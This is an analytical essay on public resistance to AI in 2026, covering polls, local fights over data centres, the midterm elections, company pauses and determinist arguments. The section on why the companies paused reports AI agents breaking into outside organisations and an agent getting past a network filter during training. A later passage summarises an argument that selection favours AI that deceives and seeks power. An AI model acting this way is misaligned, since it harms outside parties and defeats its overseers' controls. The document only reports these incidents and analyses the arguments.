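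Cochlear implants and brain chips differ most in who makes the decision. The hearing parents who chose implants for their children mostly did not belong to the community that objected, whereas the adults who tell pollsters they would refuse a brain chip are the ones who would have to buy it. Many Deaf organisations never opposed adults choosing implants for themselves. The Canadian Association of the Deaf, for example, states that it has no concern with autonomous adults who decide to have an implant, only with surgery on young children.

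Augmentation for children would be a much closer parallel, because parents would again be choosing for someone who can't consent, and a company could tell them that the device works best in a young brain. Even among adults, other people's choices can affect those who refuse. A Deaf woman who declines an implant may have fewer people to sign with twenty years later, and most Americans expect that people who refuse brain chips would also be affected if the chips spread.

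## The campaign to slow AI and the fight over data centres

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten also called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast", and people under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 or older.

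Few of these people seem to want AI stopped. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a CBS News poll published in September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Neither result shows what people would give up for a slower pace. The AP-NORC respondents could rate any number of aims as important. Most also wanted the government to grow the economy, and about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation. Someone can sincerely want slower AI, faster growth and new medicines, and her answers to such a poll won't show which she would give up first.

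Politicians can also safely ignore an opinion that most voters hold but few vote on. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found in an early 2026 survey that 65% of respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But 24% thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about as well as Donald Trump, the largest such share among the survey's eight policy areas. Many people who wanted more regulation evidently didn't see AI as a reason to prefer one party. According to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, a Marquette poll before the November elections found that Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

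### Petitions, letters and an accord

The organised campaign asks for more than most of the public does. The non-binding *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at practically all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be developed safely and there was "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, as well as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The statement is partly an expression of principle-based resistance, because proof of safety wouldn't be enough to lift the ban without public consent.

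In July 2026 employees of AI companies published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They have some power that most petitioners lack, since a company can't train a model if enough of its researchers refuse to work on it.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the cause in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, it proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Letting evaluators in does not itself slow development, though they may find a danger that justifies a delay. Coordinating the pace would slow it, but that requires all the leading companies to take part. A few days later Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide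 slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported.

President Trump also rejected a slowdown, out of concern that China would gain an advantage. Instead, on 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force. If the companies keep to it, the accord will partly meet the demand for human control, but an auditor and a committee don't limit how quickly a company trains its next model. In the AP-NORC poll, taken around this time, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

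### Why the companies paused

AI companies slowed some of their own work in 2026. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The two-week pause covered the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, also suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

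OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

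The security incidents explain these decisions much better than public opposition does. Americans were already uneasy about AI in mid-2025, and no pause followed. The 2026 pauses came within days or weeks of particular failures. They covered the kind of work that had gone wrong, such as training agents to use tools, and residents protesting about electricity bills would not have asked for a pause in that work.

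Public distrust may still have affected how the companies responded. A company facing a hostile public and a possible Senate inquiry has more reason to act visibly after an accident. But Axios reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened his inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September, too late to explain the August pause. The companies also gave their own accounts of their motives, and they would presumably rather look careful than frightened of voters. Still, it is hard to see why OpenAI would have stopped training in either month without the break-ins.

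### What people have against data centres

The largest new data centres train and run AI models. People who dislike AI have little influence over how OpenAI trains a model, but a data centre needs land, electricity and usually local approval. In one New York town, more than 350 residents attended a regular board meeting to oppose the proposed Ranalli Lysander Data Center. The board unanimously approved a moratorium, a temporary ban on building, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026).

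Opposition to data centres rose quickly in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 49% of respondents opposed new data centres in their area in February and March, and 61% did in June and July. Strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. Nearly all the respondents took part in both surveys, so the rise doesn't come from a change of sample.

Yet the same people's view of AI hardly changed. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. Heavy users of AI were also almost as likely to oppose local data centres (60%) as people who hadn't used AI in the past month (64%). Growing dislike of AI therefore can't explain much of the increase, though dislike of AI may be one reason opposition was high to begin with.

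Opponents usually give more practical reasons. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* lists higher utility bills, water consumption, noise, property values and the loss of green space. Bills can rise because a power company that builds new lines and plants for a data centre may spread the cost over all its customers. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune (2026), said the cost "doesn't go to the developer". Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* cites a Bloomberg analysis in which monthly power prices rose by as much as 267% in the worst-hit areas between 2020 and 2025, though those rises will have had other causes as well.

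PBS reports worries about dwindling water supplies in New Mexico, where Oracle and OpenAI are building a $165 billion data centre complex called Project Jupiter. It also reports that the expansion of data centres into rural America has brought conservative ranchers and farmers together with left-leaning environmental groups.

People make two different complaints about data centres and jobs. One is about the deal a town has made, because a data centre gets generous tax breaks but employs few permanent staff. The other is that the AI inside will take people's jobs. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thinks data centres represent voters' fear of being replaced by AI as well as their anger about energy prices. He may be right, but he has an interest in reading the backlash that way.

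An ABC News poll found 72% opposed to data centres in their own community and 66% opposed to building more anywhere in the United States, according to the partisan site American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). The small gap is rough evidence that people object to more than the noise and the view. The 66% could still include many people who expect higher bills wherever the data centres are built, or who sympathise with the neighbours.

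A company could meet most of these objections without changing its AI. A data centre that paid for its own power, recycled its water and ran quietly could still train the same models. Florida, Tennessee, Oklahoma and New Jersey have passed laws to protect other customers from the cost of supplying data centres, according to *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, an analysis by the law firm McGuireWoods. Such laws steer construction and make it more expensive, but they achieve very little for someone who fears machine dominance, except perhaps incidentally.

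### Counting blocked projects

The most widely quoted figures on the opposition come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026. The number of opposition groups more than doubled to 833, in 49 states. Data Center Watch's total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026).

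These totals combine projects that opponents blocked with projects they only delayed. Data Center Watch's first report, which covered two years, counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed. If the proportions were the same in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion of projects and delayed the other $93 billion.

Other trackers count only cancellations and get much smaller numbers. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) uses research by Heatmap Pro, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) uses a database kept by the research firm Sightline.

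| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | First report, two years | Blocked and delayed, separately | $18bn and $46bn |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | $156bn |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 projects, $130bn |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancelled after local opposition | 25 projects, 4.7 gigawatts |
| Sightline | Database in February 2026 | Cancelled | 9 projects |

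Heatmap Pro counted 25 cancellations, up from six in 2024, so opponents have become more effective. But the cancelled projects would have used 4.7 gigawatts, under 5% of the 106 gigawatts that BloombergNEF expects American data centres to use by 2035.

Dollar totals are a poor measure of the trend because a few enormous projects dominate them. In the second quarter of 2025 Data Center Watch found 20 projects worth about $100 billion, according to S&P Global. Three quarters later it found nearly four times as many projects, worth only about 30% more in total. Project Jupiter alone costs more than all the projects the group counted for 2025 combined, so a lawsuit that delayed it for a few months could double a year's total.

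The builders' spending rose throughout. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion of the year before, according to figures that Tom's Hardware published after the companies' first-quarter results. The $130 billion in a quarter can't be compared directly with that total. The companies' figure is what they expect to spend worldwide in one year, and much of it goes on chips. A project's announced value covers many years of building and may include phases that nobody has financed. If opponents had removed anything like $130 billion a quarter from construction, the companies' spending could hardly have grown so much.

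Delays also have causes other than protest. More than a quarter of the 110 projects in Sightline's data that were due to open in 2025 were late, and some may have been waiting for a grid connection or equipment.

### From town boards to the Texas pause

By late November 2026 the United States had 372 data-centre moratoria and 43 permanent bans, according to a count by the firm Interconnected Capital that Sunnucks cites in *Blue blowout*. Most of the country's thousands of local governments therefore have neither, and many of those that do may never have been likely sites for data centres.

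States have more power to slow the industry but have found it harder to act. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on large data centres in spring 2026, but the governor vetoed it, according to McGuireWoods' *Maine’s Near-Miss on Data Center Moratorium Is Wake-Up Call to Industry* (2026). In July, New York's Kathy Hochul became the first governor to impose one. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) explains that she used an executive order and kept negotiating over broader legislation.

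The pause in Texas affected far more planned construction. GLJ Research estimates that the state accounts for roughly a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due to open by 2030. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development". In August 2026 he stopped new data centres from connecting to the state's electricity grid until the grid operator had audited them all. On 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing them permits as well.

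The permit pause was incomplete from the start. In October two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, noticed that the regulator's automated system was still approving some construction permits. *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune story republished by La Nación, reports that the regulator suspended those permits, shut down the electronic filing system and made companies apply on paper.

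Abbott lost his seat on 3 November, and the regulator resumed normal permit reviews in mid-November, after a pause of about eight weeks. By then the grid operator had received answers from 93% of 465 projects, but its full findings were not due until 10 December. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that one of the first permits went to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, for a $24 billion data centre. The pause may not have delayed most projects, since developers could use the time for design, finance or buying equipment.

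### The November elections

Voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, and sided against the industry in all but one. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. The measures ranged from bans to non-binding advisory votes.

The campaigning news organisation More Perfect Union uses a slightly different list of 47 measures. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues calculate that 77% of the 265,967 votes on these measures favoured restrictions, an average of fewer than 6,000 votes per measure. These were small places, and probably ones where somebody had proposed a data centre or opponents had already organised, so the margin isn't a guide to how a national referendum would go. It does show that people who say they oppose data centres will turn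 out and vote that way when they have a real vote on the issue.

The effect on the larger races is disputed. Democrats won control of Congress and took the governorships of Texas and Georgia, which they had not held for decades, with candidates who campaigned partly on a moratorium. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin cite an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. But voters' main concerns were the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy.

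Both findings can be true. It is easy to say yes when a pollster asks whether a particular issue mattered, and a voter who decided mostly on the price of petrol can still call data centres a major factor. The two issues also overlap. The Republican strategist Chris Johnson said that data centres weren't the most salient issue but got "wrapped up" in the argument about affordability, especially energy prices.

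Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, called the election a referendum on Trump and his economy, and dismissed talk of an AI election as "wish-casting". Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that it looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. The size of the result supports Kovacevich's view, since Democrats had gained 44 House seats and nine Senate seats by 19 November, more than one issue is likely to explain. In Texas, Steinhauser thought an earlier and stronger stand against data centres might have helped Abbott, but given the margin he found it hard to say that Abbott would have won.

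More Perfect Union counts at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who had backed a national moratorium. To find out whether that helped them win, someone would have to compare all the candidates who backed one, including those who lost, with Democrats in similar districts who didn't.

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that super PACs backing faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Super PACs are groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Musk spent $224 million in Texas, according to More Perfect Union, and both of his preferred candidates lost.

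Politicians have since acted as if the data-centre issue could win votes, whatever its true effect. Hawley became the highest-ranking Republican to support a nationwide moratorium, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill for one in March (S&P Global, 2026). But Trump, who has backed data centres throughout, can veto such a bill, and Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, well short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

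The states are more likely to act. In New Mexico, colleagues told the legislators who proposed a moratorium in July that the idea was "dead on arrival". The incoming governor, Deb Haaland, has since promised to order a pause on her first day, and KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that legislators are discussing one of perhaps 18 months. Nathan Small, who chairs the House finance committee and was an early supporter of Project Jupiter, now supports a pause. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the original sponsors, suspects that such converts are joining the effort to weaken the rules that follow. Small says he is responding to constituents' worries about electricity prices and water. Legislators would vote for the pause whether they had changed their minds or wanted to protect the industry, so their motives will be clearer when they write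 the permanent rules.

Gina Hinojosa, who takes over as governor of Texas in January, has promised an immediate moratorium on new data-centre permits until the legislature passes new protections. *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that she wants data-centre companies to hire skilled union labour and stop using secrecy agreements. A company that accepted such terms could still build. She has also said she doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval, according to *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* in the industry newsletter Energy News Beat. That gives developers a strong reason to get their permits before she takes office. Meanwhile, a majority of the state senate has signed on to a bill that would set rules on cooling, water reporting, the grid and tax breaks from September 2027.

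### Has any of this slowed AI?

Judging from indirect evidence, public opposition has probably delayed the most advanced AI models by less than a month so far, and possibly not at all. Large data centres take years to plan and build, so companies mostly trained their 2026 models in buildings they had started before opposition surged in the second quarter of 2025. Cancelling a site also doesn't slow AI unless the chips meant for it sit idle, and a company short of chips can install them elsewhere.

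Measurements of AI progress show no slowdown, though a small one wouldn't be detectable. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single index of AI capability. In September 2026 it found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A one-month delay would lower the score by just over one point, which is too little to notice.

The companies' own pauses had a clearer effect, but mainly on OpenAI. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the August pause could have delayed that model by a few weeks at most. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 for longer, with no announced end. Competitors kept releasing models, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the incident that the Press Trust of India linked to OpenAI's September pause.

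The larger effects of the data-centre fight, if they come, will appear towards 2030. Suppose that Hinojosa imposes a one-year moratorium, that half of the Texan capacity planned for this decade already has approval, and that companies move half of the remainder to other states. The country would then be missing about 6% of its planned new capacity for a year. If total capacity doubles every year, and the missing share of the total is as large, the delay is

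delay in months = 12 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − share missing))

which comes to about one month. If none of the Texan projects had approval and none could move, the missing share would be 25% and the delay about five months. Both figures are for computing capacity in the United States. The delay to AI itself could be shorter, because companies also make progress through better methods and can give training priority over other uses. It could be longer if electricity is already the main thing holding them back, since the projects that leave Texas would then have nowhere to go.

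Several large states acting together would also make relocation harder. By More Perfect Union's count, the newly elected governors who support a moratorium threaten 41% of the data centres awaiting construction. But most of these governors will also hear from construction unions, landowners and towns that want the tax revenue. Politico, cited by The Week, expects the election results to make data centres more expensive without halting their spread.

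## The argument that competition defeats refusal

Waymo responded to New York's refusal by sending its cars to other cities, and a developer who can't build a data centre in Texas can look for land in another state. Technological determinists make a similar argument on a much larger scale. A profession or a whole country can refuse to let machines decide, they argue, but groups that delegate decisions to machines will grow richer and stronger until the refusers either copy them or cease to matter. This argument doesn't depend on what people want, so it could be correct even if most people object.

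### Why adopters are supposed to win

Allan Dafoe wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism and later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He was responding to social constructivists, scholars who study inventions close up and find people making choices at every turn. A well-known line from their side holds that technology merely opens a door. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Dafoe agreed about the door but added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". His mechanism has four steps:

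1. A new technology appears, and many groups ignore it.
2. One group uses it in a way that brings more wealth or better weapons.
3. The other groups start losing resources to that group, or fear that they will.
4. They adopt the technology too, or they shrink.

Wars are rare, so the pressure comes mostly from anticipating them. In one of Dafoe's examples, taken from the historian Thomas Hughes, Britain long kept small local power stations, which suited its preference for local control. It moved towards a national grid around the Second World War, when the local stations had become too expensive. Japan's rulers similarly did without firearms for about 200 years, until American steamships arrived in 1853 and demonstrated the power of their cannon.

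Dafoe thinks that constructivists and determinists disagree partly because they look at different scales, with constructivists studying particular events and determinists studying long-term trends. A historian could be right that protesters postponed a vote on robotaxis in San Francisco, and a determinist could also be right that the vote made no difference to how people travel in 2080.

He also told 80,000 Hours that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, which could leave societies more room to choose. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Japan could hold out for so long because it was an island. How long a society can refuse therefore depends on how much pressure its rivals can put on it.

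Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that people have little choice over the course of technology. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. Much of their evidence comes from inventions that separate people arrived at independently. In 1886 an American and a Frenchman independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. The Aztecs, cut off from Europe for more than 10,000 years, also had irrigated fields, cities on grids and tax collectors. If this pattern holds, one country's refusal to develop a technology mainly changes who invents it.

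Barnett and colleagues argue that whether people can do without an invention depends on its substitutes. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas also generate electricity, but nuclear weapons had no substitute. Barnett and colleagues consider AI closer to the weapons because it could raise output in almost every kind of work. They think AI tools that only assist people won't be an adequate substitute for AI that works without them. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate such a technology, but don't think governments can forgo it.

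Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, answers the determinists point by point, noting for example that the Aztecs knew about the wheel and put it on toys but didn't use it for transport. Drago also objects that nobody could prove the theory wrong, because if a society does without an invention, a determinist can reply that the invention gave no decisive advantage or that not enough time has passed.

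The example of the wheel is evidence against the idea that each problem usually has one efficient solution. It is weaker evidence against Dafoe's version, in which a society can develop in its own way until a stronger one arrives, as the Spanish did. The complaint about proof is more serious, because to answer it a determinist would have to say in advance how large an advantage is decisive and how long it takes to have an effect.

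### A capability is not yet a use

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) puts forward the most abstract form of determinism, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The path to these capabilities matters little. Even if nobody funds research on brain implants, for example, general progress in surgery, materials and computing should eventually make them easy enough to develop with little effort.

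Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop even with endless effort. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research continued elsewhere.

He also notes that obtaining a capability doesn't mean that people will use it in a particular way, or at all. On this view, software that can sentence criminals may be unavoidable, but a court still has to decide to use it. The same applies to an implant that sharpens a healthy person's mind. Most of the refusals that pollsters record are refusals of a particular use, so the conjecture alone can't defeat them. The argument also needs the competitive pressure that Dafoe describes.

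Resistance can be worthwhile even if it only changes when a capability arrives. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) calls a general halt to technology unrealistic and extremely costly but considers limited restraint sensible. Even if everything will eventually be invented, people would be better off getting protective inventions before dangerous ones. Delaying the dangerous ones could also give people time to build institutions that can handle them.

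In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies natural selection to AI systems themselves. Selection requires variation, a way for traits to pass from one generation to the next, and differences in how well variants spread. AI systems meet these conditions because developers build many versions and base new ones on those that worked, while customers abandon the rest. Hendrycks expects competing companies and armies to favour systems that take over human roles, gain power and deceive people when that helps. This can happen without anyone intending it, since a manager contributes to the selection simply by choosing an assistant that finishes the job without asking for approval.

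This reasoning can lead to conclusions that are too strong. The political scientist Samuel Bagg thinks some version of the Darwinian account of culture is quite likely true, but denies that social scientists must therefore substantially change how they work. We can know that selection happens without knowing which traits it favors. If a regulator heavily fines banks for loan refusals that no officer has read, software that waits for an officer to read them becomes the better product. *The Future of Human Evolution*, an essay on Bostrom's website, describes the general idea as controlling evolution by modifying the fitness function, the rules that determine which traits succeed. Hendrycks himself proposes limits on what AI agents may do and institutions that encourage cooperation.

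### Seventy-three years or eleven

How much time refusers have depends mostly on how much faster the adopters grow. Suppose that refusers produce 90% of the world's output and adopters 10%, and that both grow at steady rates. The refusers' output after *t* years is 90 × e^(rt) and the adopters' is 10 × e^(at), where *r* and *a* are their growth rates. The two are equal when the adopters have made up a ninefold difference:

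time = ln 9 ÷ (a − r)

The natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. If adopters grow 3 percentage points a year faster, they catch up after about 73 years, and if they grow 20 points faster, after about 11. (These are continuous growth rates. With ordinary annual rates of 2% and 5%, it takes 76 years.) The adopters' share of output rises like this:

| Years | 3-point gap | 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|
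| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 13% | 45% |
| 20 | 17% | 86% |
| 40 | 27% | over 99% |

With the smaller gap, refusers remain the large majority for a working lifetime. They also get richer, and at 2% growth their output more than quadruples by the time the adopters catch up. It isn't obvious that they would have to give anything up, unless the adopters threatened them or outbid them for things in fixed supply, such as land. With the larger gap, a government elected this year might leave its successors only one or two terms to respond.

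No large economy has grown anywhere near 20 percentage points faster than the rest of the world for a decade. Such growth could still be possible, since no economy has had machines that could do nearly all its work. But the determinist's claim that refusal will fail soon depends on something like the second column, and the determinist has to show that *delegation* would produce that growth.

### How refusers could change the sum

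The formula assumes that refusers don't respond to adopters, though they own nine-tenths of the economy at the start and could copy part of what adopters do. If refusers let AI advise but kept the final say, and this gave them two-thirds of the growth advantage, a 3-point gap in annual growth would shrink to 1 point, and adopters would need 220 years to reach half the economy. But copying can also end a refusal, if people keep making exceptions until they have nothing left to decide.

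Taxing the adopters helps refusers less than one might expect. If refusers took a fifth of the adopters' output for themselves every year, the ratio of adopters' output to refusers' would have to grow 15-fold from its starting level before the two groups had equal incomes. This would take 90 years instead of 73, or 13.5 instead of 11 with a larger growth gap. The delay is short because the transfer leaves the growth gap unchanged. A tax that discouraged adopters from investing would do more, because it would reduce the gap.

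Refusers could also exclude adopters from their markets, or deny them chips and machinery. These measures could be very effective while refusers buy most of what the world sells, but they would work less well each year. Refusers would also have to stay united even though any one of them could profit by trading with adopters. Outlawing adoption is simplest within one jurisdiction. New York can keep driverless taxis illegal, so it doesn't have to outcompete Waymo. Preventing adoption in other countries would take a treaty or force.

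Adopters may also gain a single jump in output rather than lasting faster growth. If software did 30% of an economy's work instantly and people did the other 70% at their old speed, output could rise by at most 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). The adopters' output would go from 10 to about 14 while the refusers' stayed at 90, and after that both would grow as before. The adopters would keep growing faster only if machines kept taking over more of the remaining work or sped up invention. Barnett and his colleagues expect both.

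Much of the public objection is also narrower than a rejection of all AI. In polls, people often accept AI that informs or assists but refuse AI that decides alone. Acting on that objection brings only the competitive disadvantage of keeping a person in charge. This disadvantage could be enormous in missile defence, where a few seconds matter. In parole hearings, a state has to pay an official's salary, but it won't lose cases to a faster state because prisoners can't take them elsewhere. A company that has to pay someone to read a dismissal file before firing a worker won't lose its market to one that doesn't, unless it fires people constantly. Competition might therefore force people to give up the final say in trading and warfare but let them keep it in courts for as long as they are willing to pay for it.

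Drago hopes that competition can favour people too. Renewable energy cost more than fossil fuels for a long time, but governments and investors supported it until it could compete. He expects a large market for AI tools that keep workers competitive, because people threatened by automation will pay to stay employed. The renewable energy example supports steering more than refusal. It also partly supports the determinists, since renewable energy had to become cheap before it could win. Drago admits that workers are powerful customers only while they have wages, so these tools would have to arrive early.

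### Erosion from within

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how refusal can also fail without a foreign rival. Institutions such as companies and governments serve people partly because people control them through votes and purchases, and partly because they need people to function. AI could reduce that need, which could in turn weaken people's control. The argument doesn't require an AI that plots against people or a moment when anyone hands over power.

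A bank, for example, might automate small loans because the software makes fewer mistakes, then larger loans because the first step went well. Each decision makes sense on its own, but after ten years few employees know how to judge a borrower. Staff who object to the next step have little leverage, because the bank no longer needs them and would lose nothing if they went on strike. Customers can switch banks, but the other banks have automated their lending too.

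Governments have similar reasons to listen to their citizens, because they need them to earn taxable wages, staff offices and serve in the police and army. A ruler whose soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd has to think about what the crowd wants. If machines did this work and the companies that owned them paid most of the tax, the government would depend on those companies instead. *Water Above the Ocean*, a blog post by a determinist who disagrees with Mechanize's optimism, argues that citizens whose work has no value would have to rely on kind rulers or on whatever power they had left, and considers both unreliable.

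Kulveit and his colleagues add that losses in one area can speed up losses in another. Companies that grow rich from automation can fund lobbying against limits on it, and AI that writes much of what people read could change what they want. This last effect is a particular problem for anyone counting on public resistance, because people might stop objecting while they still could.

The reply is that governments have always had reasons to heed people besides needing their work. Most pensioners don't work, but politicians court them because they vote. Norway remains a democracy although it earns a great deal from oil, which takes few workers to extract. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and many countries that found oil under autocrats still have autocrats. That suggests voters should settle the rules on machine decisions while employers still need their work and treasuries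 still need their taxes. In November 2026 American voters could still throw out a governor, and politicians in both parties responded to their anger about data centres, so this kind of erosion of voters' influence hasn't gone very far in the United States.

It is also hard to say what would count as early evidence of gradual disempowerment. A fall in the share of income going to wages would fit, but it could have many other causes. More direct signs would be officials who can no longer explain or reverse the decisions they sign, and strikes that fail because software keeps the service running. Neither requires advanced AI, and the Polish job-centre clerks may already be formally in charge of decisions they rarely make.

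### When one person's enhancement becomes everyone's problem

Competition could put pressure on people who refuse augmentation even if no employer or law requires it. Suppose 100 equally able lawyers at a firm compete for ten partnerships, so each has a 10% chance. If five of them get an implant that makes them certain to be chosen, the other 95 compete for the remaining five places, and their chance falls to about 5%. If ten get the implant, the others have no chance. If all 100 have brain surgery to get it, each is back to a 10% chance.

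After the first five lawyers had implants, it would be reasonable for any of the others to want one, and for all of the lawyers to wish that nobody had started. One lawyer's refusal therefore does little good, while a rule that bound the whole firm would leave everyone's chances as they were. Most Americans in Pew's 2021 survey expected that people would feel this pressure to get brain chips.

The example leaves out any useful work the lawyers do with their sharper minds. Supporters of augmentation can fairly say that if an implant helped a researcher find a cure for dementia, people without implants would gain too, and a ban would deprive them of the cure. The case for collective limits is strongest where the benefit is mostly a higher rank, as in exams and promotions, and weakest where it is new knowledge. A regulator couldn't easily separate the two, because the same implant would serve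 both.

Countries might race as well. A government that believed its rivals were producing cleverer engineers would find it harder to keep augmentation illegal at home. Yet the determinists' own reasoning suggests that some races would be slow. Barnett and colleagues discount the absence of human cloning as a counterexample because cloning would take decades or centuries to bring meaningful competitive advantages. Gene editing of embryos would also be slow, since an embryo edited in 2030 wouldn't become a working engineer until the 2050s. An implant for adults could bring an advantage sooner, but it would have to do more than move a cursor.

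By then AI may have removed much of the competitive pressure to augment people. An employer who wants faster analysis can rent more software immediately, without waiting for staff to recover from implant surgery. If Barnett and his colleagues are right that machines will outcompete people at nearly every job, machines will probably outcompete people with implants too. In that case, competition would override people's refusal to let machines make decisions but put little pressure on their refusal of augmentation. Ambitious people might still want implants to compete with one another for the remaining positions.

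### Races that nobody wants to win

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, challenged the assumption that AI development is a race in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Many people who feared advanced AI had dismissed slowing it down as hopeless, and she thought they hadn't examined the idea much. She pointed out that people often pass up valuable technologies, and that an AI race differs from an ordinary arms race because the technology may kill the winner.

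Some invented numbers show how much this changes. Two countries decide whether to race for powerful AI. Leading is worth 10 to a country and following is worth 4. If both hold back, each gets 8. If both race, each has an even chance of leading, so racing is worth 7 on average. Now suppose racing could cause a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The chance of disaster is 30% if one country races, and 50% if both race and cut corners.

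| One country's choice | Rival holds back, no danger | Rival races, no danger | Rival holds back, danger | Rival races, danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 8 | 4 | 8 | 2.8 |
| Race | 10 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 |

Without the danger, a government would benefit from racing whatever its rival did, but the danger makes racing worthwhile only if the rival races too. Self-interest alone would make two governments that shared this view of the risk prefer to hold back, provided that each could check on the other.

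But they might not share it. A leader who thinks the risk is 5% is still in the first situation, because racing alone is then worth 9.5 and holding back is worth 8. Much therefore depends on evidence about danger and on whether governments can verify what a rival is doing. President Trump's worry about China makes sense if he thinks the risk is low or doubts that China would stop.

Grace's reply, which appeals to self-interest, also does little against gradual disempowerment. It gives even a selfish government a reason not to build AI that could escape control, but a bank that automates its loans runs no such risk. The bank gains from delegating, while the rest of society bears any loss of influence.

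### If adoption is slow

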